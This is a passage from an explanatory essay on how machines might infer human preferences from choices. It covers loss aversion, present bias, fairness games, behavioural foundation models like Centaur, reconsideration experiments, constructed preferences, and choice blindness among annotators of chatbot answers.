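
The error matters most when a machine uses small choices to make large ones. Rabin discusses a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who refused a bet with even odds of losing $100 or gaining $200. Under expected utility, someone who would refuse that bet across a wide enough range of wealth should also refuse a hundred such bets together. Yet almost anybody would accept the hundred, which gain $5,000 on average and lose money only about once in 2,300 times. A loss-averse person can refuse one bet and accept the hundred without contradiction, because the gains in the bundle nearly always outweigh the losses. If a machine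 used expected utility to interpret her refusal of the single bet, it would keep her whole pension in cash. Asking her about one year's return at a time could have a similar effect. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler, whom Rabin cites, argue that investors demand such high returns from shares partly because they check for losses every year.

A machine could avoid Rabin's absurdity by attributing her refusal to her beliefs about the odds. Someone who cares only about the average payoff will refuse the $150 bet if they think their chance of winning is below 40%. The machine would then try to reassure her about the odds, which wouldn't help because she already knows they are even.

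### How strong and how general is loss aversion?

The loss aversion estimate of 2.25 came from 25 graduate students choosing between imaginary bets, and researchers still use it in simulations of financial markets. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. That narrow range is for the average across the literature and is little help in predicting the value for any one person or study. In the paper's 2021 working version, single estimates run from 0.04 to more than 23.

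The working paper summarises two earlier meta-analyses that found less loss aversion. Neumann and Böckenholt looked only at choices between consumer brands and got 1.49 from their basic model, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between studies. Walasek and colleagues fitted the same model to the raw data from 17 articles on bets with both gains and losses, and got 1.31. By the same calculation as before, these differences are large enough to change whether the average person would take the $150 bet.

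| Source of λ | λ | Value of an even bet to win $150 or lose $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | −37.5 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | −22.8 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, basic model | 1.49 | +0.5 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | +9.5 |

The results also seem to depend on who takes part. About half the studies in Brown and colleagues' collection used university students. When Jonathan Chapman and colleagues ran surveys with real money on representative samples of Americans, around half the participants gave losses less weight than gains, compared with roughly a quarter in student samples. Many accepted bets that would lose them money on average. If this is right, a machine that assumes a λ of 2 for every user will get the direction of the effect wrong for much of the public. It might hold back a service change that would bring a user gains of 15 and losses of 10, even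 though she would welcome it.

Other critics doubt that λ is a fixed trait. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart found in 2015 that they could make loss aversion disappear or reverse by changing the range of gains and losses that people saw in the experiment. Many laboratory studies offer larger gains than losses, so a loss of $20 may be the worst on the list while a gain of $20 is only mid-sized. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that researchers had often mistaken other things, such as a reluctance to change, for loss aversion. The replication by Ruggeri and colleagues doesn't settle this dispute, because λ can be estimated only from bets that mix gains and losses, and most of the 1979 questions involved only gains or only losses.

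My reading of the evidence would be too strong if it treated λ as either a myth or a constant.

Most studies find that losses weigh more than gains, but how much more varies with the people and the bets offered. A machine would do better to estimate this ratio, λ, for each user, starting from a wide range of values, than to fix it at 2.

The machine would also have to work out the reference point. An employee who expected a bonus of $1,000 and gets $800 may feel that she has gained $800 or lost $200. About three quarters of the estimates in Brown and colleagues' working paper use zero as the reference point, and only 3% use what people expected. Zero is reasonable for a bet in a laboratory, but elsewhere nobody tells the machine what the person is comparing her outcome with, and a change of wording may be enough to shift the reference point.

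### Delay and present bias

Most people would rather have a good thing sooner. The standard model allows for this with a discount factor γ, which shrinks the value of an outcome by the same proportion for each day of delay. A person who discounts in this way never changes her mind just because time has passed. The quasi-hyperbolic model adds the present-bias factor b, an extra discount on everything that is not immediate:

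U = u(today) + b × [γ × u(tomorrow) + γ² × u(the day after) + …].

With b = 1 this is the standard model. A lower b means that the person gives special weight to today.

For example, a woman with b = 0.7 might be considering exercise that lowers her well-being by 6 on the day, because of the effort, and raises it by 8 the day after. Over so short a time γ is close to 1, so it can be left out. The day before she exercises, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so she values the plan at 0.7 × (8 − 6) = +1.4 and books a class. On the day itself the effort is immediate, so she values the exercise at 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4 and doesn't go.

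A machine that assumes b = 1 will infer from her booking that the benefit is greater than the effort, and from her absence that it is smaller. If it sees only her absence, it may estimate the benefit at less than 6 when it is really 8. Or it may take the benefit to be 8 and infer that she is extremely impatient, since with b = 1 she would stay at home only if γ were below 0.75 a day. At that rate, $1,000 in a month would be worth 18 cents to her now, and the machine would have to predict that she never saves anything. As with the refused bet, the model allows only one explanation for a small choice, and that explanation implies something absurd about large ones.

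One missed exercise class is weak evidence of present bias, because the person may have had a sore knee. Chance events should sometimes lead people to do more than they planned and sometimes less, so experimenters look for changes that go mostly in one direction. In 2015 Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger asked students to divide tedious computer tasks between two dates, first in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. The second time, the students assigned about 9% less work to the earlier date than they had planned. The same students showed very little present bias when they divided money.

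Meta-analyses have found the same difference. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) covers 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide money or work between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates. The average b was about 0.98 for money and 0.88 for effort. The effort average comes from only 24 estimates in nine studies, and researchers seem to have been more likely to report strong present bias than weak. Most corrections for this selective reporting put b for effort at 0.90 to 0.93, but one raises it to 0.99, which is almost no bias.

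*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covers 86 studies that use a wider range of methods. It finds a b of 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. The estimate for effort falls between those for money and for things people consume directly. The gap probably arises because people don't consume money when they receive it. Someone who gets $20 today may spend it next week, and someone who will get it next week can often borrow until then, so choices about money are weak evidence of how people weigh a pleasure now against a pleasure later. A machine that estimated b from a user's financial choices would probably underestimate how often she will abandon a diet.

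The woman skips the class only if her b is below 0.75, so at the average for effort she would go. Her case is within the normal range, but a machine that expected everybody to behave like her would mistake too many real changes of mind for present bias. Imai and colleagues also mention an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours removed much of the present bias, so an order for lunch placed at breakfast may reveal different preferences from one placed at the counter. Which preferences a machine should act on depends on whether present bias is a mistake, and the formula doesn't settle that.

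### Fairness and other people's welfare

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about her own money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. Few groups have played it that way since Werner Güth and colleagues first ran the game in 1982. In 2004, Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues combined results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders rejected 16% of offers.

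Most of those players were students in rich countries. Joseph Henrich and colleagues took the game to 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers, and found much more variety. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who rarely rejected even low offers, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders rejected offers of more than half. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and relied more on cooperation outside the family. No society behaved as pure self-interest predicts. But a machine that had learned what counts as fair from American students would have been wrong about most of these societies.

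Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple model of such behaviour in 1999. For two people, it is

U = own money − a × (amount by which the other is ahead) − g × (amount by which the other is behind),

where each bracket counts as zero if it doesn't apply. The number a measures how much a person minds having less than the other, and g how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that a is at least as large as g. Consider a responder with a = 0.5. If she accepts $2 out of $10, the proposer is $6 ahead, and her utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Rejecting gives both players nothing and a utility of 0, so she rejects. An offer of $3 is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = +1, and she accepts it.

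A machine that equates her utility with her own money must treat rejecting $2 as a mistake. Under the softmax rule, with β = 1 and utility measured in dollars, she would make this mistake 12% of the time. If she rejects half of all $2 offers, the machine can fit her choices only by setting β to 0. That setting treats her choices as random and so ignores the considerable information they contain about what she wants. If the machine then negotiated on her behalf, it would accept lopsided deals that she would have refused.

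A machine can also mistake a proposer's self-interest for generosity. Suppose responders always accept $4 but reject $2 half the time. A selfish proposer who expects this will offer $4, because he then earns $6, whereas offering $2 would earn him only $4 on average. To separate fear of rejection from concern for others, experimenters use the dictator game, in which the other player can't reject the offer. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis found that people still gave away about 28% on average, though more than a third gave nothing. Both motives therefore seem to influence ultimatum offers, and a machine can't infer from those offers alone how much of each a given person has.

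Fehr and Schmidt's formula is only an approximation. It predicts that a dictator will give either nothing or half, depending on whether g is below or above 0.5, but many people give something in between. It also leaves out intentions. Armin Falk and colleagues let proposers choose between two divisions, one of which was always 8 for themselves and 2 for the responder. When the other was an even split, 44% of responders rejected the 8–2 offer. When the other was 10 for the proposer and nothing for the responder, only 9% did. The 8–2 offer paid the same in both cases, so no formula based only on the final amounts can explain the difference. The option the proposer passed over changed what the responder would accept, which is hard to reconcile with the economists' assumption that well-being doesn't depend on which options were available.

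### Models trained on millions of choices

Researchers built all these formulas from their own ideas about how people choose. They can also collect a large number of choices and use a neural network to find the pattern. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, describe an early success by Joshua Peterson and colleagues, who in 2021 trained a network on about 13,000 problems of risky choice. The network captured regularities that 21 existing theories had missed. It also reproduced the S-shaped value function of prospect theory without being given it, but the results also showed that the value people put on an outcome depends on the other options available.

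Centaur extended the approach beyond risk. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) describes how Centaur's developers wrote out 160 psychological experiments as plain text, including more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, and further trained an existing language model on that text. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything the participant has seen and done so far. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, reports that Centaur predicted better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

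Some critics suspected that Centaur ignored the experiments and simply continued patterns in people's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet tested this on similar models by blanking out what participants saw and the feedback they got. This removed about 76% of what the models had learned, so choice history alone can't explain their success. Centaur has a more serious problem when it must produce a whole series of choices without a real person's record. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a test using a game in which people try unfamiliar options more often when they have many turns left. Centaur predicted real players' next moves about as well as a specialised model did, but it didn't show this pattern when it played by itself. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), small changes to the wording of moral scenarios often made language models' answers diverge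 from people's, although Centaur did better than some of the others.

Research in 2026 has reduced the computation needed for the predictions and tested them more widely. Oh and Gobet matched Centaur's accuracy on new participants with a model less than a hundredth of its size, though larger models still did better on new kinds of experiment. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) built a far smaller model from established ideas about memory and learning. It predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. When they used the model to simulate choices, it reproduced 9 of 13 known effects in decisions about risk and delay. The other four included people's tendency to take fewer risks in a setting that encourages loss aversion.

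Predicting individuals remains hard. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) assembled a larger collection of experiments with over 200,000 participants. Centaur improved predictions on tasks it had not been trained on, but telling language models a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details barely changed how well they predicted that participant's choices. The study also found that the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting human behaviour, which is a reason for caution about using chatbots in place of human participants. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) uses more direct information about individuals, predicting a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

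Several critics object that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that two systems can produce the same outputs by quite different processes. Oh and Gobet accept that such models don't explain how people choose. They suggest using the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that researchers can see how much a theory is missing. Centaur's developers did this with an experiment on choosing between products. They looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and a simple theory didn't, and revised the theory until it fitted as well as Centaur.

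The objection goes further for inferring preferences, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even for an observer who can predict everything a person will do. Better prediction alone therefore can't solve the problem. Suppose a model correctly predicts that the woman will book her exercise class and then stay at home. She may have a present bias and value the benefit at 8, as before, or she may have no present bias, enjoy making plans, and value the benefit at only 5. The model's predictions would be equally accurate in both cases, but a friend who talked her into going would leave her better off by 2 in the first and worse off by 1 in the second.

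## Experiments that separate mistakes from preferences

A machine that manages money for the woman who refuses an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 can interpret her refusal in three ways. She may be making a mistake, and would accept if she thought of the bet as one of hundreds of small risks she will face. She may want what she chose, because losing $100 would upset her more than winning $150 would please her. Or she may have a habit of turning down bets, which makes her miss some good ones but saves her the effort of evaluating each one. If she is mistaken, the machine should take such bets for her, and if she minds losses that much, it should decline them. If she is saving effort, it could evaluate each bet itself and take the ones that are good by her standards.

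Her refusals look the same in all three cases, so some economists have tried showing people which of their choices conflict and watching what they do about it.

### People revisiting their own choices

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, began by asking 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who picked lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A instead of C. Participants' payments could depend on their answers. About 85% accepted the six standard rules. To check that people weren't simply agreeing to everything, the researchers also offered each rule in reverse, such as one that gives C to a person who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 10% accepted these.

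The participants then chose between lotteries that had led people to break these rules in earlier studies. Participants who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, so accepting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. Finally, the computer displayed each accepted rule beside the choices that broke it. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In 47% of the 468 conflicts they changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13% they dropped the rule, and in 37% they changed nothing. These percentages varied widely between rules.

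| Rule | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way when the same question comes up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: taking away an option you didn't pick changes nothing | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: swapping a part that two lotteries share changes nothing | 55% | 0% | 41% |
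| Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third one changes nothing | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the lottery with the better chances of good prizes | 29% | 21% | 49% |

People break the rule of independence when they choose 3,000 pounds for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. A machine designed to correct people's choices for the effects described by prospect theory would need evidence that breaking this rule is a mistake, and that evidence is weak. It became weaker when Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated this part of the experiment online with 500 people. Participants who had accepted independence and broken it changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, the same rate as for participants who had accepted and broken the senseless reverse of independence.

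In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball gave 596 Cornell students imaginary choices between retirement investments and presented the same choice in several formats. One format might show a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, while another showed the resulting 25% directly. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed both on a screen and asked, without stating any rule, whether it made sense to choose the same way or differently. Students could keep both answers, change either one or swap the two. About half of the screens were placebos, showing two answers that already agreed.

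Of these students, 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks later. They made their answers consistent in 46.0% of the conflicts but changed their answers in only 1.9% of the placebos. Over the two sessions, their inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and their intransitive choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

One inconsistency didn't shrink. Some students chose differently at a later stage of an investment depending on whether they had passed up a safe alternative to get there. The rate of this inconsistency was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Perhaps what these students had given up mattered to them, as the proposer's other option mattered to responders in the ultimatum game.

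The revisions leaned slightly towards riskier investments. Yet when Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model of choice to the answers, they found no clear change in risk aversion, while the variance of the random error fell by about 70%. Their explanation is that most of the students were fairly tolerant of risk from the start, and that slips had made them look more cautious than they were. In the softmax rule, this means that reconsidering raised β and left the utilities roughly unchanged. That would be good news for AI developers, whose models already allow for random error. But the model is based on the assumption that the students' true preferences satisfy expected utility theory, so it can represent any lasting dislike of losses only as caution or noise.

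### How prompting can produce a revision

An experimenter who points out a conflict may imply that people ought to remove it. Benjamin and colleagues noticed afterwards that their screens read "In one question you chose" one option, "but in another question you chose" the other, and they recommend replacing "but" with "and". The placebos show that people don't change their answers just because someone asks again. But the placebos can't rule out pressure to be consistent, because a placebo screen contains no conflict for anyone to be embarrassed about.

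Results from Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study hint that some people were complying. Participants with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence rule as to drop the rule (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores did the two about equally often. If people changed their choices because the rule convinced them, one would expect careful reasoners to favour it at least as strongly as the others did. People who changed their choices to fit the rule also did so faster than people who dropped it. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as a possible sign of a stronger preference, but it could equally be a sign of deference.

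Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman let people revise some of their risky choices without mentioning any rule or conflict. Benjamin and colleagues report that an index of consistency with expected utility rose from 0.676 to 0.761, where 1 is perfect. Some of the increase in consistency therefore occurs without prompting, though much less than with it.

Prompting can also work in the other direction. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the reversed rules had made the standard ones look better than they deserved, so they left the reversed rules out. They also used lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. In one of their problems, the computer draws a number that decides which column applies:

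| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Option 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options give a 20% chance of €30, but Option 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and Option 2 only 38%. Option 1 is therefore the better choice under the dominance rule, and it is worth 36 cents more on average. However, someone who takes Option 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing and learning that Option 2 would have paid €30. Someone who takes Option 2 can miss out on at most €21, by getting €9 when Option 1 would have paid €30. When Graham Loomes and colleagues used a version of this problem in 1992, 42% of people took the dominated option.

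Herweg and colleagues presented four rules to each of 237 people and let all of them revise, including those who had rejected a rule from the start. Nielsen and Rehbeck had let people revise only if they had first accepted the rule. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and obeying the rule, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About a quarter of the 948 cases fell clearly into one group or the other, and 70% of those were intentional. Dominance was the only rule for which mistakes were as common as intentional violations.

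Two experiments with similar designs thus support opposite conclusions, partly because they differed in who was allowed to revise, and partly because the lotteries in the later one made regret easy to imagine. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, re-analysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They conclude that people treat violations as mistakes only for the rules on irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of the harder rules even when someone points them out. If so, a person who keeps a conflicting choice hasn't necessarily endorsed it.

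Reconsideration can show that a person rejects one of two choices when she sees them side by side, but it is harder to show that the choice she keeps is closer to what she wanted all along. The best evidence is that the answers of Benjamin and colleagues' students matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time before revision and 72.2% after, so the students seemed to be moving slightly towards stable answers. Asked why they had revised, students said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake at first. In another 38.4%, they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted, which sounds more like a preference formed along the way than one recovered. A machine that used the method on its users would also choose which conflicts to show them and how to word them, and in the experiments, both seemed to affect the answer.

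### Risk patterns in tasks without risk

Another way to detect a mistake is to build a task in which the preference in question can't affect the right answer. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) does this for attitudes to risk. In the lottery, a participant receives the contents of one box opened at random from 100, of which ten contain $25 and the rest are empty. In what Oprea calls the lottery's mirror, the participant receives 10% of $25 for certain. The mirror is worth exactly $2.50 whatever a person's attitude to risk, so anyone who values it differently has made a mistake.

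Participants made the mistakes with mirrors that prospect theory predicts for lotteries. They overvalued small percentages and undervalued large ones, often as strongly as with lotteries, and they appeared loss-averse even though nobody could lose anything. People who made more of these errors with mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average payoffs. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of valuing something made up of separate parts. On this account, a woman who would pay $37 for a 1% chance of $1,000 may be bad at working out what it is worth, and a machine buying for her should pay no more than about $10.

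The paper quickly drew objections. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, found that 75% of participants had made errors on questions testing whether they understood the task. These participants gave very noisy answers and picked plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. The remaining 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly, so the match between mirrors and lotteries came from confused participants. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, added the criticism that, for 55% of subjects, the method for eliciting values violates the basic rule that more should never be worth less.

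Oprea replied that the link between a person's errors with mirrors and their behaviour with lotteries is about as strong among participants who made no errors in training. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, written for the blog where Simonsohn had presented the criticism, he adds that he wasn't rejecting prospect theory, which has always described behaviour while leaving open what exactly it describes. Kahneman and Tversky had based the shape of their value function partly on how people respond to gains and losses without risk.

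The criticism considerably weakens the claim that complexity explains most of the pattern. If people who understand the mirrors value them correctly and still treat lotteries as prospect theory predicts, something about risk itself must matter to them. But the confused participants may resemble people choosing an insurance policy, most of whom would also fail a comprehension test on the terms. A machine would have better grounds for correcting a choice if it first checked whether the user had understood the offer.

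### Saving mental effort

The woman with a habit of refusing bets is neither confused nor expressing a taste. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths have developed a way to study such cases, which they call resource-rational analysis. It assumes that people use the best method of deciding that their minds can carry out, counting the cost of the thinking:

value of a method = expected utility of the choice it leads to − cost of the time and effort it takes.

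The researcher specifies the problem a person faces, the mental operations available and how much time and effort they take. The researcher then calculates the best method under those limits and compares its predictions with what people do. Where they differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues have applied this to anchoring, the effect by which the digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for wine. In an invented example, a man would bid $30 for a bottle if he thought for long enough. He has just written down the digits 94, so he starts from $94 and adjusts. Each step of thought halves the distance to $30. Each dollar of error lowers his utility by 1 unit, and each step lowers it by 5. The first three steps take him to $62, $46 and $38, reducing the loss from error by 32, 16 and 8 units. A fourth would reduce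 it by only 4, less than the 5 he would lose by thinking, so he bids $38. A man with the same tastes who starts from $14 stops after one step, at $22, for the same reason.

Their bids differ by $16 because of a meaningless number, yet neither would have gained by thinking longer. They can't know the exact savings in advance, but they could learn from experience roughly when to stop. If an error costs twice as much, each man takes one more step, and the bids become $34 and $26. The theory therefore predicts that the bias will shrink when more is at stake and grow when thinking is harder, whereas a fixed taste for wine shouldn't change with either.

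A machine that took the bids at face value would conclude that the first man likes the wine much more than the second. One that treated anchoring as a plain mistake might urge him to think harder, which would mean losing 5 in effort to save 4. A machine that modeled how he chose his bid would infer that the wine is worth $30 to him and bid that amount, since its calculations take no effort from him.

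The weakness of the approach is that nobody directly observes how much effort thinking takes. With enough freedom to choose which mental operations are available and how much effort they require, a researcher could make almost any behaviour look sensible, and Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would return. Researchers can check their assumptions by varying the stakes or the time available. Nielsen and Rehbeck found some direct evidence that effort deters people from resolving conflicts in a version of their experiment where participants had more conflicts to deal with. Participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 65% at the last, so some of them had probably tired of the task.

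### Judging welfare when choices conflict

If experiments can't always show which of two conflicting choices is the mistake, a cautious machine might act only where the choices agree. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, turned this idea into a rule that counts option x as better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They prove that, under weak assumptions, the rankings contain no cycles, and that any criterion that settles more comparisons must sometimes overrule a choice. Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents it as an advantage that the rule needs no theory of hidden objectives.

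Suppose a man can have salad, soup or a burger for lunch. When he orders in the morning, he ranks salad first, soup second and the burger third. When he orders at the counter at noon, he ranks the burger first, salad second and soup third. He never takes soup when he could have salad, so the rule counts salad as better than soup. But he prefers both salad and soup to the burger in the morning and the burger to both at noon, so the rule doesn't settle either of those comparisons. A machine that follows the rule would not bring him soup when salad is available, but it would have no basis for choosing between salad and the burger, which is the choice he would most like help with. If his noon ranking were the exact reverse of his morning one, the rule would not settle any of the three comparisons.

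The word "never" also makes the rule sensitive to rare mistakes. A woman who presses the wrong button once in a thousand times has chosen the disastrous option while the safe one was available, so we can't use the rule to conclude that the safe option is better for her.

Bernheim and Rangel deal with this by excluding some choices as inadmissible, for example because the person misunderstood the options. A press of the wrong button is easy to exclude. But if the machine also excludes everything the man orders at noon, it gets a complete ranking with salad at the top, and if it excludes his morning orders instead, it gets one with the burger at the top. The ranking then depends almost entirely on which choices are excluded. Reconsideration experiments could help justify some exclusions, since a choice that someone withdraws after seeing it clearly is a good candidate, provided that the prompting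 didn't cause the withdrawal.

### Is there a rational self to uncover?

The error-free preferences that these experiments are meant to uncover may not exist. Infante and colleagues accuse economists of treating a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell, and of blaming the shell for every error. To "purify" a person's preferences is to strip the shell away. Psychologists can explain much about the shell, including how attention, memory and mood affect choice, but nobody has offered a psychology of the agent inside, whose rationality economists simply assume.

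Removing every error from a person's choices may not leave a ranking that ignores how the options are arranged. Someone might pick cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when fruit is there. An economist may say that the position distracts her from what she really prefers. But even with perfect information, attention and self-control, she might find whatever is in front of her more tempting, and it is hard to say what error of reasoning she would be making. In that case, if a machine infers a single true ranking of cake and fruit from her behaviour, that ranking comes from the machine's own assumptions.

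The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can use purified preferences without believing in an inner agent. In a passage that Benjamin and colleagues quote, he describes them as an account of "what matters most to this flesh-and-blood individual", which she can accept or dispute. *The Econ within or the Econ above* extends this defence by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, which suggests a flawless reasoner inside her. Structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who also thinks that preferences shouldn't run in a circle, has attitudes that don't fit together, whatever process produced them. Purifying her preferences means making them coherent, which doesn't require a hidden self who had the right ranking all along.

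This seems to me the best answer available, though it gives a machine less than it might hope for.

It removes the need for an inner agent, but there is usually more than one way to make a set of attitudes coherent. The woman with circular preferences can break the circle by giving up any one of her three preferences, and coherence alone doesn't favour one over another. She has the best claim to choose, and could do so on a screen much like the ones Benjamin and colleagues showed their students. If the woman in the cafeteria sees both of her choices and is content to eat whatever is at the front, her attitudes are already coherent and a machine has nothing to correct.

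## Studies that question the same person twice

If a preference exists before anyone asks about it, two equivalent questions should get the same answer. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested this by changing a question's wording, the options presented with it or the day they ask it. When the answers differ, the person may have formed the preference while answering, from whatever the question brought to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, and it would be expected if, as Infante and colleagues suspect, people have no inner rational agent. Alternatively, the person may have had no opinion, which political scientists call a non-attitude, and answered anyway to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

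Both are harder for a machine to handle than the mistakes described in the last section. Someone who picks a lottery by mistake still has a preference that the machine could in principle recover, but someone expressing a non-attitude has no preference to recover.

### The classic experiments

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. One bet in each pair gave a very good chance of a small prize, such as a 99% chance of $4, and the other a modest chance of a large one, such as a 33% chance of $16. The students chose a bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate these preference reversals with real money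 and tighter procedures, but the reversals persisted. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when they name a price and more on the chance of winning when they choose. Some AI developers ask annotators to compare two answers and others ask for a score, and these methods could likewise produce different rankings.

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 framing problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. In one version, 72% of participants preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. The other version described the same programmes by the number of deaths, and only 22% preferred the one under which 400 people would certainly die. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the test in 36 samples in 2014 and found an effect about half as large. Each participant in the original study saw only one version,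 so it shows how much wording can change a group's choices but not which people would have switched.

The decoy effect is a direct problem for the softmax rule. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto gave people a choice between two products, A and B, and then added a decoy that was clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. Hardly anyone chose the decoy, but it raised A's share by about 9 percentage points on average. The softmax rule doesn't allow this. With three options it gives

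P(A chosen) = exp(β × u(A)) / [exp(β × u(A)) + exp(β × u(B)) + exp(β × u(decoy))],

so a new option makes the denominator larger and can only lower A's share. Suppose people split evenly between A and B, and 2% would pick the decoy. The rule predicts 49% each for A and B. If A in fact gets 59% and B 39%, a machine with β = 1 will infer that A is better by 0.41, though the same people are indifferent when they see only the pair. Adjusting β doesn't help, because no value of β makes A's share go up.

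The decoy effect has replicated less well than the other two. Shane Frederick and colleagues reported in 2014 that it appears when people compare products by numbers, such as a price and a quality score, and mostly vanishes when they see pictures or try the products. Chatbot answers are long pieces of text, so the effect may be weak for them too.

The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin tosses. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, which is hard to explain if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion on the questions. Later studies also found unstable answers, but researchers disagree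 about why. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people's opinions were quite stable but vague questions obscured them. In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues found much more stability when they averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same topic.

People can also disagree with themselves about something they have just felt. Kahneman distinguished experienced utility, which is how good or bad each moment feels, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad the whole episode seems afterwards. In 1993 he and his colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds during which the water warmed by one degree but still hurt. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one. How people remember pain seems to depend mostly on the worst moment and the end, and very little on how long it lasted.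 In a 2003 trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, those whose doctor prolonged the procedure with a milder ending also remembered it as slightly less unpleasant. A machine that learned from these people's choices would give them more pain, but it would have to overrule those choices to minimise their total pain.

### Annotators who overlook a swap

In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Johansson's group called this choice blindness.

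Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people doing the kind of work that produces RLHF data notice when their choice is swapped. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset released by Anthropic and picked the better answer in each pair. For half of the pairs, the next page showed the chosen answer alone and asked why the participant had selected it. On four pairs per person, 200 in all, that page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants objected in 18 cases, so 91% of the swaps went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people didn't report any.

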